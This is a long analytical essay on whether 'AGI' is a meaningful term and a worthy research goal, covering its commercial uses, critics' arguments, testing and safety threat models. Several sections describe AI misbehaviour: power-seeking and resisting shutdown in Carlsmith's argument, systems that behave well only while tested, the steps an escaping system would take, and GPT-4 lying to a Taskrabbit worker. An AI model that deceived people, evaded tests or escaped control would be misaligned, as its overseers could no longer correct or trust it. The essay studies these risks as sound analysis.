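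Other leaders have rejected the term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he found it imprecise and loaded with hype, and preferred "powerful AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in an interview for Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. Shortly afterwards, Brockman ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era".

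Altman said that people at OpenAI would rather talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Hanna and Bender could fairly point out that this replaces one undefined term with another, much as "AGI" replaced "AI". Amodei did somewhat better by describing a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks. People can check how long a system works by itself, but the comparison with a Nobel Prize winner is open to the same objection as "human-level intelligence". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, makes that objection to another phrase OpenAI has used, "generally smarter than humans".

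Nvidia's Jensen Huang has changed his position most quickly. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that he first declared AGI in March 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He thought an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On 26 August, he told investors on a call that "for many tasks" AGI had already arrived, but that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". Eleven days later he congratulated OpenAI on Astra in a post on X, reprinted in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia processors and that "AGI has arrived", and ended with "400K GPUs coming online next".

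Huang's statements don't directly contradict one another, since a milestone can be senseless and already reached. But "AGI for many tasks" drops the requirement that the intelligence be general. The post contains no definition of AGI, and TechSpot comments that both declarations sound like attempts to sell chips.

Huang's self-interest doesn't make him wrong, but evidence is a better guide than his word. OpenAI could have provided such evidence with GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work, which comes closer to the charter's criterion than games or mathematics problems do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left it out. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, and OpenAI did publish strong results on other tests, but the company's president announced an AGI era without the score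 most relevant to the company's own definition of AGI.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that AGI is a marketing term, but disagreed that it is irrelevant to OpenAI. He thinks the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. At the time, investors valued OpenAI at more than $852 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* also connects Brockman's phrase with the planned share sale, but says he may well be right.

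The timing also fits the critics' account. OpenAI did not declare AGI while doing so would have set off a dispute with Microsoft over licences and payments, and its president welcomed the AGI era about four months after the clause ended. But Astra was also much more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, so either the contract change or the better model could explain the timing.

In *The AGI Inquisition*, the technologist Monroe (2026) calls AGI a "meta marketing term" and describes a wave of online abuse against Bender, Gebru and other critics around the time of Astra's launch. He thinks companies partly orchestrated the abuse, but he offers no evidence that they were involved. His request that people who announce AGI show their work is reasonable even without that evidence.

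### What follows if people use the word to sell

A marketing term can have an exact meaning, as "horsepower" does, though "organic" gained one only gradually. American farmers sold "organic" food for decades while different certifiers applied different rules, and the word became a national standard in 2002, when federal rules took full effect. The word still helps sell food, but a farm can now fail to qualify for it. An authority that didn't profit from the answer made this possible. AGI has no such authority, and the nearest thing to one, OpenAI's expert panel, existed on paper for six months.

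AGI can't serve as a measurable target as long as the people who gain from reaching it also decide what counts, but it doesn't follow from the sales talk that the term is meaningless. This conflict of interest discredits declarations such as Huang's. It is a much weaker objection to the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published almost a year before Astra's launch. No company's licence depends on that definition, and a company can't meet it just by announcing that it has, though the definition has other problems.

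Hanna and Bender's claim about public money and policy needs more evidence than they give. They argue that promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. But Stargate was a plan for private investment, so it is better evidence of political support than of public spending, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. They also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who suggested that AI could help with traffic and homelessness, but his suggestion was about AI in general. Politicians had other reasons to favour the industry, including competition with China, and someone would have to separate these from the promise of AGI to show how much it mattered.

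AI companies can reply that their business no longer depends on the term AGI. Huang made this argument to investors in August. He said the important thing was that AI now does useful work and generates profitable tokens, the small units of text by which companies often charge for a model's output. A firm that pays for programming help needs the program to run, whether or not the model counts as AGI. Engineers can likewise try to raise a model's score on tests of computer use without mentioning AGI. Since April, even OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft have depended on dates rather than on whether it has achieved AGI.

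This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the whole industry rests on a word, though it applies better to customers than to investors. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter was $96 billion, about twice the figure a year earlier, and $89 billion of it came from data centres. The companies building data centres are spending partly on what they expect AI to do later, so Nvidia's sales reflect those expectations as well as AI's current usefulness. Share prices depend even more directly on expectations, which a promise of AGI can influence.

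Anthropic is a rough test of whether the term itself attracts investors. Amodei avoids it, yet Information Age reports that Anthropic was preparing its own share sale at the same time as OpenAI, so a company can apparently attract investors without it. Hanna and Bender could answer that "powerful AI" is the same grand promise under another name, which is largely true. But their complaint is then about extravagant promises, and it would still apply if everyone stopped using the term "AGI".

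The term still has one formal role, in OpenAI's mission. *Our structure* states that this mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and as a public benefit corporation OpenAI must advance it. If AGI is a "spiritual concept", as Brockman put it, a regulator or shareholder would struggle to show that OpenAI had neglected that duty. Hanna and Bender's charge that vagueness helps executives avoid accountability is strongest here, and higher revenue does not answer it.

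## Should AI research aim at AGI at all?

OpenAI's mission statement takes for granted that somebody should build AGI. Gebru, of DAIR, and Torres think nobody should, partly because of the idea's link to eugenics. They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on that history. They argue that engineers can't make a system safe without knowing its purpose, and that nobody can specify the purpose of a system that does everything.

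### Testing a system that has no stated use

Gebru and Torres doubt that anyone can test a system under "standard operating conditions" if its makers advertise it as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", in a passage quoted by Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. Before a bridge opens, by contrast, engineers specify the traffic and wind it has to withstand and check the design against those figures. A drug company likewise tests a drug for a specified disease, dose and type of patient.

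Suppose a clinic buys a program whose stated use is transcribing English dictation by one doctor in a quiet room. A tester records 300 notes, asks a typist to write down exactly what the doctors said, and counts the words the program changed, dropped or added. If the notes contain 30,000 words and the program gets 600 wrong, its error rate is 2%. The clinic can set a stricter limit for drug names and doses. If it later wants to use the program in a noisy emergency room, the old result doesn't apply, but the tester can make new recordings.

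Suppose the clinic gives its staff an assistant that attempts any request. A nurse asks it to translate a consent form, a receptionist asks whether a rash is dangerous, and a manager asks which jobs to cut. The clinic has no recording to check these answers against, and experts may disagree about what a good answer is.

It is also hard to know which requests to test. If a tester picks 3,000 requests at random from all those that users will ever make, and the assistant handles every one safely, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand requests. But nobody can sample requests that users haven't thought of yet, so 3,000 successes on existing requests give no such assurance about future ones.

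Gebru makes a similar comparison in the AI Now Institute interview *Frugal AI*. A speech recogniser takes a limited kind of input and produces a defined output, while ChatGPT accepts and produces almost anything. She gives the example of Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates many languages and that some doctors use for patient notes. Older speech recognisers misheard words, but Whisper sometimes invents whole passages. In one case, she says, it turned a remark about a man wearing a necklace into a report that he had killed people with "a terror knife". If the doctor hasn't kept the recording, nobody can check the transcript against it.

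Whisper is reasonable evidence that broad models can make new kinds of mistake, but poor evidence that nobody can test them, because testers can find invented text by comparing transcripts with recordings, as the clinic's tester would. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and a co-author of *Stop treating 'AGI'*, recommends a similar approach. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that policymakers should decide what the technology ought to be useful for and what someone has to demonstrate for each use. A hospital could check an assistant's summaries of 500 real discharge letters without knowing whether the assistant is any good at law.

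A general-purpose computer has no stated use either, but chipmakers can still test processors thoroughly because they specify exactly what each instruction must do. Nobody has a comparable specification for a language model's answers, so testing one use at a time is the best available substitute.

This approach can't cover uses that nobody has declared. Drug approval has the same problem, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. Researchers estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses. But a drug's side effects are often similar from one use to the next, whereas an AI assistant that writes letters reliably may give dangerous advice about a rash.

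Stating what a system is for also doesn't guarantee a good test. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a program from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases. Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can certify an assistant as safe for everything, but a customer can still find out whether it is safe enough for one job.

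### Six traps

Mitchell and her fifteen co-authors, who come from universities, non-profits and companies including Google, address their paper to AI researchers. They object to treating AGI as the whole field's "north star". They describe six traps that make it hard to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they use one word for different goals and assume they agree. Many researchers know that privacy and fairness are also contested terms and argue about them openly, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider healthy. With AGI, the familiar word makes the argument seem unnecessary. Salvaggio (2025), one of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors, gives an example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* from a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser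 on AI. The definition of AGI shifted from a system that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" to merely "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and then to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio says the last definition would cover automatic telephone switchboards.

"Supercharging bad science" is the trap of making claims too vague to refute. In 2022, for example, a team that presented its model as a step towards AGI said the model showed signs of "imagination" because it could link objects in a picture with a wider context. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the team used an everyday word without asking whether the model had anything like the human faculty. Vague claims also make it easier for researchers to pass off exploratory results as confirmation. If they try a model on twenty tests and get one striking result,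 they should treat it as a hunch and check it on new tests. But if they claim only that the model is closer to AGI, almost any lucky result will seem to confirm what they expected.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say researchers are "presuming value-neutrality" when they present a choice about values as a technical matter. Their examples are Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and Warne and Burningham's purely statistical approach to g. In his interview with Hendrix, Salvaggio says policymakers should treat AGI as a political proposal and ask whether they would accept the same proposal if it came with any other technology.

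In a "goal lottery", researchers adopt goals because of luck or incentives rather than merit. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades while the industry invested in expert systems, which follow rules written by hand. The networks' revival in the 2010s owed much to chips that happened to be good at doing many calculations at once. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think incentives now influence the choice of goals in a similar way. For instance, researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and prestige, even when the scores are a poor guide to how a model works in practice. Supporters of AGI could cite the same history in their defense, since the people who kept working on neural networks were pursuing a goal that most of their colleagues had dismissed.

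"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that someone will have to repair later. It arises when developers rely on a system's breadth to put off deciding what it should do. The paper lists eight things that "general" can mean, including handling many tasks, coping with data unlike the training data, and surprising people. Mitchell's example is training data. Developers gather newspapers, social media posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, and call the mixture general instead of finding out what is in it. This leaves them little basis for predicting what the system will do.

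The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is leaving out the people and disciplines that could improve a system. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, and eight years later technology companies still had no proper solution. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that pursuing AGI makes exclusion worse because developers who promise expertise in every field see less need to consult experts, and because few organisations can afford the computers it requires. However, labelling photographs is a narrow task, so the Google example shows that a specific goal doesn't protect people by itself.

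Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the paper's section on bad science exists independently of AGI. The argument therefore depends on whether AGI makes the problems worse, which is plausible but largely untested. Researchers could test part of it by comparing how often results are overstated in papers that invoke AGI and in otherwise similar papers that don't.

### A better definition, or other goals?

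Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, pursue many worthwhile goals instead of one, and involve more disciplines and more of the people affected in choosing them. Specific goals would make it harder for a developer to exploit the gap between what the public thinks a goal means and what the developer is building. Pursuing many goals would include spreading computing power more evenly among different approaches. Mitchell used to work on technology that assists disabled people, which aims to help particular people do particular things. She thinks the excitement about AGI pushes such work aside.

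Someone could accept that the traps are real and still think that AGI is a good goal that needs a better definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit "Levels of AGI" with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about risks, and concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They still reject the view, partly because people usually want AGI to unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think people now attach so many hopes and fears to the word that even a good definition wouldn't stop them from using it to demand money and power. The record of the companies' leaders supports this last point.

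If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This fits badly with their call for specific goals, because it is at least as vague as AGI and closely resembles OpenAI's mission. They defend it by arguing that researchers have established methods for finding out whether a technology meets the needs of groups such as patients or consumers.

Vague goals have also guided successful science. In 1971 the United States began a "war on cancer", although cancer is more than a hundred diseases and nobody could say exactly what victory would be. The campaign funded a great deal of basic biology, and treatments since then include imatinib, a drug that blocks one abnormal protein in a type of leukaemia. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI, and its researchers later created AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of those researchers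 received a share of a Nobel Prize for it.

In both cases a grand ambition attracted people and money, but the researchers who succeeded were working on a problem with a definite test. Laboratories can check whether a drug blocks the protein, and they can compare AlphaFold's predictions with real proteins. These examples support having an inspiring aim, as long as specific goals guide the daily work. They don't show that the aim has to be AGI, and Salvaggio points out that computer scientists have plenty of ambitious problems to choose from.

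### What AI researchers said they preferred

Many AI researchers seem to think AGI shouldn't be the top priority. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) includes a survey of its community. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% thought it more important to design systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" than to pursue AGI directly. The other 23% put AGI first.

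The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, with most of the rest in Asia and Europe. Respondents could skip topics, and only about 55% answered the questions on AI reasoning, so the 77% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

The wording also favours the popular answer, since hardly anyone wants an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. The two options are compatible, too, because a company could try to build an AGI with acceptable risks. A clearer question would have asked whether researchers should aim at AGI even if it were safe.

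In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Some may therefore have ranked AGI lower because it seemed out of reach rather than undesirable. AI has advanced a lot since the report appeared in March 2025, so their answers might be different now.

### Has general intelligence proved its worth?

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be valuable, even for humans, though people who want AGI usually assume it is. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years without general intelligence, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in the wild, so intelligence seems to help individuals. But larger-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction as species, because large brains go with longer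 pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. When an asteroid wiped out about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, small bodies and flexible diets helped animals survive, but palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the advantages.

The paper's boldest claim is that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that leads a species to endanger its own existence, for example with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If so, even an AGI that did exactly what people wanted would be dangerous, because the danger would come from general intelligence itself.

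The comparison with horseshoe crabs is lopsided because it sets a whole lineage against a single species. Humans belong to a line of mammals more than 200 million years old, which has also survived mass extinctions. Species without intelligence may also endanger themselves. Some geologists think early cyanobacteria, one of the paper's main examples of long survival, set off a global ice age by releasing oxygen.

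A more basic objection is that people want AGI to cure diseases or earn money, which intelligence has a good record of doing, and not to help their species survive for 450 million years. The paper replies that these benefits have to outweigh the new dangers, and that humans have so far created threats to their own survival faster than they have learned to control them. This is a fair point about risk, but it abandons the original comparison, since a short-lived species could still lead much better lives than a long-lived one. The reply supports only the modest conclusion that people who want to build AGI should have to explain why general intelligence is worth having and show that the risks are manageable.

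### Would narrow tools be good enough?

Gebru wants engineers to build tools for specific tasks, as they do in other fields. She points out that nobody designs one vehicle to carry a single person, a hundred people or a helicopter over both land and sea. Her preferred examples are small organisations that work on languages they know well. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand collects recordings to help revive the Māori language, Lesan works on Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP on Ghanaian ones. She suggests that such groups share data and offer customers a common interface, so that a buyer who needs several African languages doesn't have to deal with each group separately. Her institute calculated that a one-off investment of $400,000 would provide computing that costs almost $2 million a year to rent from a cloud company.

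Small groups struggle to find backers, however. When Meta announced a single model that translates 200 languages, 55 of them African, some investors told small language companies to close, according to Gebru. Acting on an announcement was hasty, but the investors' view had some precedent. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on experts' knowledge.

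Sutton's argument is about methods, and a general method can produce narrow systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. The success of single language models across many fields is a better argument against narrow tools, because a specialised program may perform worse than a general one. Gebru's examples are among the most likely exceptions. Large models learn mostly from existing text and recordings, which are scarce for many African languages, so a group that collects good data from speakers has a real advantage.

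### Safety researchers who also prefer tools

Some safety researchers also reject AGI as a goal. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to stop companies from building systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. He proposes hard caps on the computing power companies use to train and run AI. Developers whose systems combine the three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection.

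Max Tegmark has called for "tool AI" that people can control and use for specific goals. Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things but have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world.

Aguirre and Gebru disagree about which AI tools are acceptable. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre accepts "oracles" that have general knowledge but only answer questions. He adds that a tool can still be dangerous, as a chainsaw is, but not in the way a pet tiger is. Gebru objects to general chatbots even if they use few resources. The table applies their stated principles to four systems.

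| System | By Gebru's principles | By Aguirre's principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A speech recogniser for Māori | Good: it has a defined task | Acceptable: it is narrow |
| An oracle that answers questions on any subject | Bad: its task is undefined | Acceptable with care: it doesn't act by itself |
| The imagined office system | Bad: its task is undefined | Near or over the limit: it works alone, across many jobs, better than people |
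| A face recogniser for border guards | Bad: it helps officials to mistreat refugees | Outside his main concern: it is narrow |

Their reasons differ as well. Gebru objects to harm that AI companies do now, such as taking artists' work without permission and exposing low-paid workers to traumatic material. Aguirre mainly fears that people will lose control of AI. He also warns that a handful of giant companies could come to run much of the economy, and Gebru shares this worry about concentrated power.

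The two camps sometimes make similar claims about testing but mean different things by them. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argue in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems "that cannot be safely tested". That wording would also fit Gebru and Torres's argument, but Cohen and colleagues are worried about systems that plan well enough to recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A stated purpose wouldn't solve this problem, since a program built only to trade shares might do the same.

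The shared conclusion hasn't made the two groups allies. At a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru called the belief in saving humanity from future AI "a secular religion". She said Bengio had gone into "full-blown Doomer mode" after talking to Tegmark, and that warnings about future AI help people dismiss the harm AI does today.

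They would also need different laws. A cap on computing power would restrict the giant general models that both Gebru and Aguirre oppose, but it wouldn't help a refugee misidentified by a small face-recognition program. A rule that every AI product must have a stated use might help the refugee's lawyer, but a company could still train the kind of system Aguirre fears and keep it for its own use.

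## Do warnings about dangerous AI depend on general intelligence?

Aguirre describes the AI he fears as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Critics of AGI doubt that "generality" and "intelligence" have definite meanings, so they may suspect that the danger is also poorly defined. Many safety researchers reply that they can describe the danger in terms of what AI systems can do, without using either word.

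### Capabilities instead of intelligence

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, advised people in 2023 to "talk about capabilities, not intelligence" when discussing AI risks. People can test whether a system has a particular capability, such as finding flaws in a bank's software. The French AI safety centre CeSIA quotes the advice in its textbook and notes that most AI laboratories already describe their goals in terms of capabilities.

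Krakovna's main reason for avoiding the word "intelligence" is that it leads to arguments that have little to do with danger. People associate it with being conscious, alive or humanlike. They also tend to think of mathematical ability before political skill, although skill at manipulating people may be more dangerous. When a machine does something impressive, someone can always answer that it lacks real understanding. Krakovna also lists the word's links to harmful ideologies as a reason to avoid it, and so partly agrees with Cave and Gebru.

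The change of wording matters for Maudlin's imaginary table of replies. Even if the table has no intelligence, as he argued, its replies could still persuade a bank clerk to make a fraudulent transfer. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) likewise proposes measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because systems whose output only seemed superintelligent would still transform the world.

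A definition of AGI can avoid the word "intelligence" and still require breadth. CeSIA's example of a definition based on capabilities, from OpenAI's charter, requires a machine to outperform people at *most* valuable work. The political scientist Allan Dafoe avoided that requirement with the term "advanced AI". According to *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, the term refers to systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, whether or not they are general. The drawback is that it now covers most chatbots on the market.

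Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend comparisons between people and machines in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a web page for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody can say which of two siblings is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but that it seems silly to call them equal if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. Counting skills is a weak argument by itself, because someone could count each of two thousand chess openings as a skill. Their better point is that AI only has to surpass people at the much shorter list of skills "of immense practical importance".

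Bostrom made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that if someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, because it might be good at test questions and little else. He suggested assessing six kinds of skill instead: improving AI systems, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money.

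Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans "in virtually all domains of interest", which requires breadth but not a single hidden faculty. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he added that some profound issues arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence to replace people "across the board".

### The argument in six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, makes an argument that requires AI to have a narrower range of abilities than Bostrom's does. He uses "intelligence" as a loose name for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and says that "very little will rest on the term". He doesn't think AGI is necessary for the danger, and instead describes systems with three properties.

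A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power to whoever does them very well, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach objectives. AlphaGo does this, but a language model that writes a business plan on request does not, unless it uses the plan to pursue its own objective. A planner has *strategic awareness* if its model of the world covers power over people. It could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if someone tried to turn it off, and would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo lacks this because its model covers only the Go board.

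With these three properties, Carlsmith's argument needs neither "intelligence" nor "AGI":

1. By 2070, developers will be able to build systems with all three properties at an affordable cost. (Empirical: a forecast about technology.)
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use such systems. (Empirical: a claim about markets and governments.)
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use. (Empirical: a claim about engineering.)
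4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, of more than $1 trillion in total. (Empirical.)
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (Empirical.)
6. That loss will destroy humanity's long-term potential. (Mainly a value judgement.)

Planning can lead a system to seek power because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any objective. A system whose only objective is to raise a factory's output has a reason to stop people from closing the factory. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that real systems will act on it or that engineers can't prevent them, which are the questions in the third and fourth premises.

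Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true. His 2021 figures were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Changing only the third figure to 80% would give about 10%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These are personal judgements about a distant date, and he calls them highly unstable. But none of them is an estimate of whether g exists, so someone convinced by Shalizi's criticism of g would have no reason to change them.

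Carlsmith's own terms still need scrutiny, and he admits that confusion about ideas such as planning and objectives is one of the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. A critic could also demand evidence that a test of "planning" measures planning, just as critics do for tests of intelligence. He answers that a system counts as a planner if treating it as one gives good predictions. If engineers tried to shut a program down in ten different ways and it found a different way around each attempt, "it is trying to stay on" would be a useful description, whatever was happening inside the program.

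### Misuse and loss of control

The danger that people will misuse AI depends least on general intelligence. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert could develop a biological weapon with a model that is powerful only in biology, and that large cyberattacks don't need AGI either. The article compares such a model to a gun in the hands of a toddler. It predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in everything else.

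When someone misuses a narrow AI system, that person supplies whatever the system lacks. A program might predict how a change to a virus affects its spread, even if it can't write a sentence. An expert who misuses it brings the motive, the plan, the laboratory skills and the ability to keep a secret. A beginner would need more help from the machine, such as advice on what to buy and what to do when a step fails. So even for misuse, generality matters more when the user has less expertise.

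Some of Transformer's other examples are weaker evidence about narrow AI. The article mentions translators who have lost work, and the flattering behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may have contributed to several suicides. But GPT-4o is a broad model that can also write programs and explain tax law. Its example shows that a system can be dangerous without being an AGI, but not that a narrow system would have done the same harm.

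Loss of control is different because no person supplies the missing abilities. Transformer concedes that this risk does "rely on the existence of AGI". A system that escaped from its developers would probably have to notice that they might stop it, find a weakness in their security, copy itself to other computers, pay for those computers, and avoid detection. That takes several abilities in one system, or in a group of systems working together.

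A dangerous system still wouldn't need every human ability, so Transformer may have conceded too much. An escaped system, for example, wouldn't have to make coffee or appreciate a poem. Carlsmith thinks even specialised systems could be very dangerous if they plan and have strategic awareness. His examples include a system highly skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself, and another that controls automated weapons. He adds that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can act much like a single general one.

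People can lose control of a program with almost no abilities. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself between computers much faster than he had intended. It disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Administrators were able to stop it within days by studying the code and closing the holes it used, because the program couldn't invent a new method in response. The systems in Carlsmith's argument would be harder to contain because they would adapt to people's efforts to stop them. Adapting requires some flexibility, and strategic awareness requires fairly broad knowledge of people and institutions. His argument therefore assumes abilities well short of AGI but considerably broader than a single skill.

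A system also wouldn't need to be good at every step that a person would take. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle meant to keep programs out. GPT-4 told the worker that it had poor eyesight. Its testers had set the task and helped with some of the steps, so this was far from an escape. But GPT-4 got past a puzzle it couldn't solve by persuading a person to solve it.

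An AI system's weaknesses can also help people opposing it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could beat any professional. He slowly surrounded its stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board, a tactic that another program had discovered. Jagged abilities might therefore let people regain control of a system far better than them at most things. However, they would have to find the weakness in time, whereas Pelrine could practise and lose without consequences.

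### How closely must the abilities be linked?

If loss of control requires several abilities at once, it matters whether AI systems develop them together. Krakovna expects them to. She accepts that developers could produce planning, scientific research and manipulation separately, but thinks all three are likely to improve as models get larger. This brings back generality in a weaker form than the single faculty Spearman proposed. The claim is only that abilities improve together, but it still needs evidence.

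Suppose that people can lose control of an AI system only if it has four abilities, each above some dangerous level. The chance that a new model has all four depends on how common each one is and how strongly they are correlated.

| Share of new models with each ability | Share with all four, if the abilities are unrelated | Share with all four, if they always occur together |
| --- | --- | --- |
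| 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 95% | 81% | 95% |

Correlation between the four abilities matters a great deal while each is rare. Suppose each ability appears in one model in ten, and a model is dangerous only if it has all four. One model in ten thousand would be dangerous if the abilities were unrelated, and one in ten if they always occurred together. Once nearly every model has each ability, correlation hardly matters. So as long as all four abilities keep becoming more common, correlation affects how soon a dangerous system appears more than whether one ever does.

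AI skills might keep improving together without any deep connection between them. One reader of Krakovna's advice said that the simplest answer to sceptics is that several companies are openly trying to build AI that is good at everything. This is Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which developers improve each skill separately because customers want them all. Carlsmith gives some reasons why customers might want them all. The torch and camera in a phone are worse than a good torch and a good camera, but people would rather carry one device. One assistant for email, travel and appointments is easier to manage than three, and factory owners don't want to buy new robots every time they change their products.

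Developers in a contingent world would have more choice, though. They could leave out a dangerous ability that wasn't very profitable. Carlsmith suggests that a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, would be much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. The argument for loss of control would fail if one necessary ability stayed poor in every system and nothing could substitute for it. But software around a model can partly make up for a missing ability. GPT-5 couldn't store memories, for example, but OpenAI's adapter later let GPT-6 Astra carry its earlier work forward in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

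We can't tell from existing data how separable the abilities are. The strong correlations between AI models' benchmark scores mostly concern subjects such as mathematics and coding, and a correlation doesn't show whether any model has reached a dangerous level. For safety, it matters more whether developers can remove a harmful ability and keep the useful ones. Some pairs look hard to separate. For example, a negotiating assistant that works out what the other side believes has also learned something about which lies the other side would accept. Training the assistant not to lie would change how it uses this ability but wouldn't remove it.

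Another reader asked why anyone would build AI that is highly capable of deception. The reader suggested that open-ended training may produce the ability by accident, but then the discussion is about something people usually call intelligence. Another commenter therefore wanted to keep phrases such as "cognitive ability" alongside "capabilities". "Cognitive ability" helps explain why these skills often go together, and it excludes capabilities such as the strength of a robot's arm.

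The commenter is right that "capabilities" alone covers too much. But the singular "cognitive ability" suggests one underlying ability, which the evidence has not established. Carlsmith avoids this problem by inviting anyone who dislikes the word "intelligence" to substitute a list of "cognitive abilities". He also thinks that things that differ in many ways can still be compared. For example, a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack.

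In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) tie fears about AI more closely to theories of intelligence. Their "realists" think intelligence is one universal capacity, and their "pluralists" think it is many capacities that can't be compared on a common scale. In their account, realists worry mainly about superintelligence and look for a unified way to control it, while pluralists worry about different harms in different settings, such as biased software in courts.

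This may well describe how many researchers think, and Oldenburg and colleagues present it as a spectrum, with some researchers worried about both kinds of danger. But the logical connection is weak. A pluralist could accept all six of Carlsmith's premises, because they require a system to be good at certain tasks, not to rank high on a universal scale. Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge a problem for pluralism. If people can't judge machines by measures that make sense to them, they will struggle to tell whether a machine is dangerous. They suggest that pluralists look instead at relations between systems, such as how dangerous one agent is to others. Krakovna recommends something similar.

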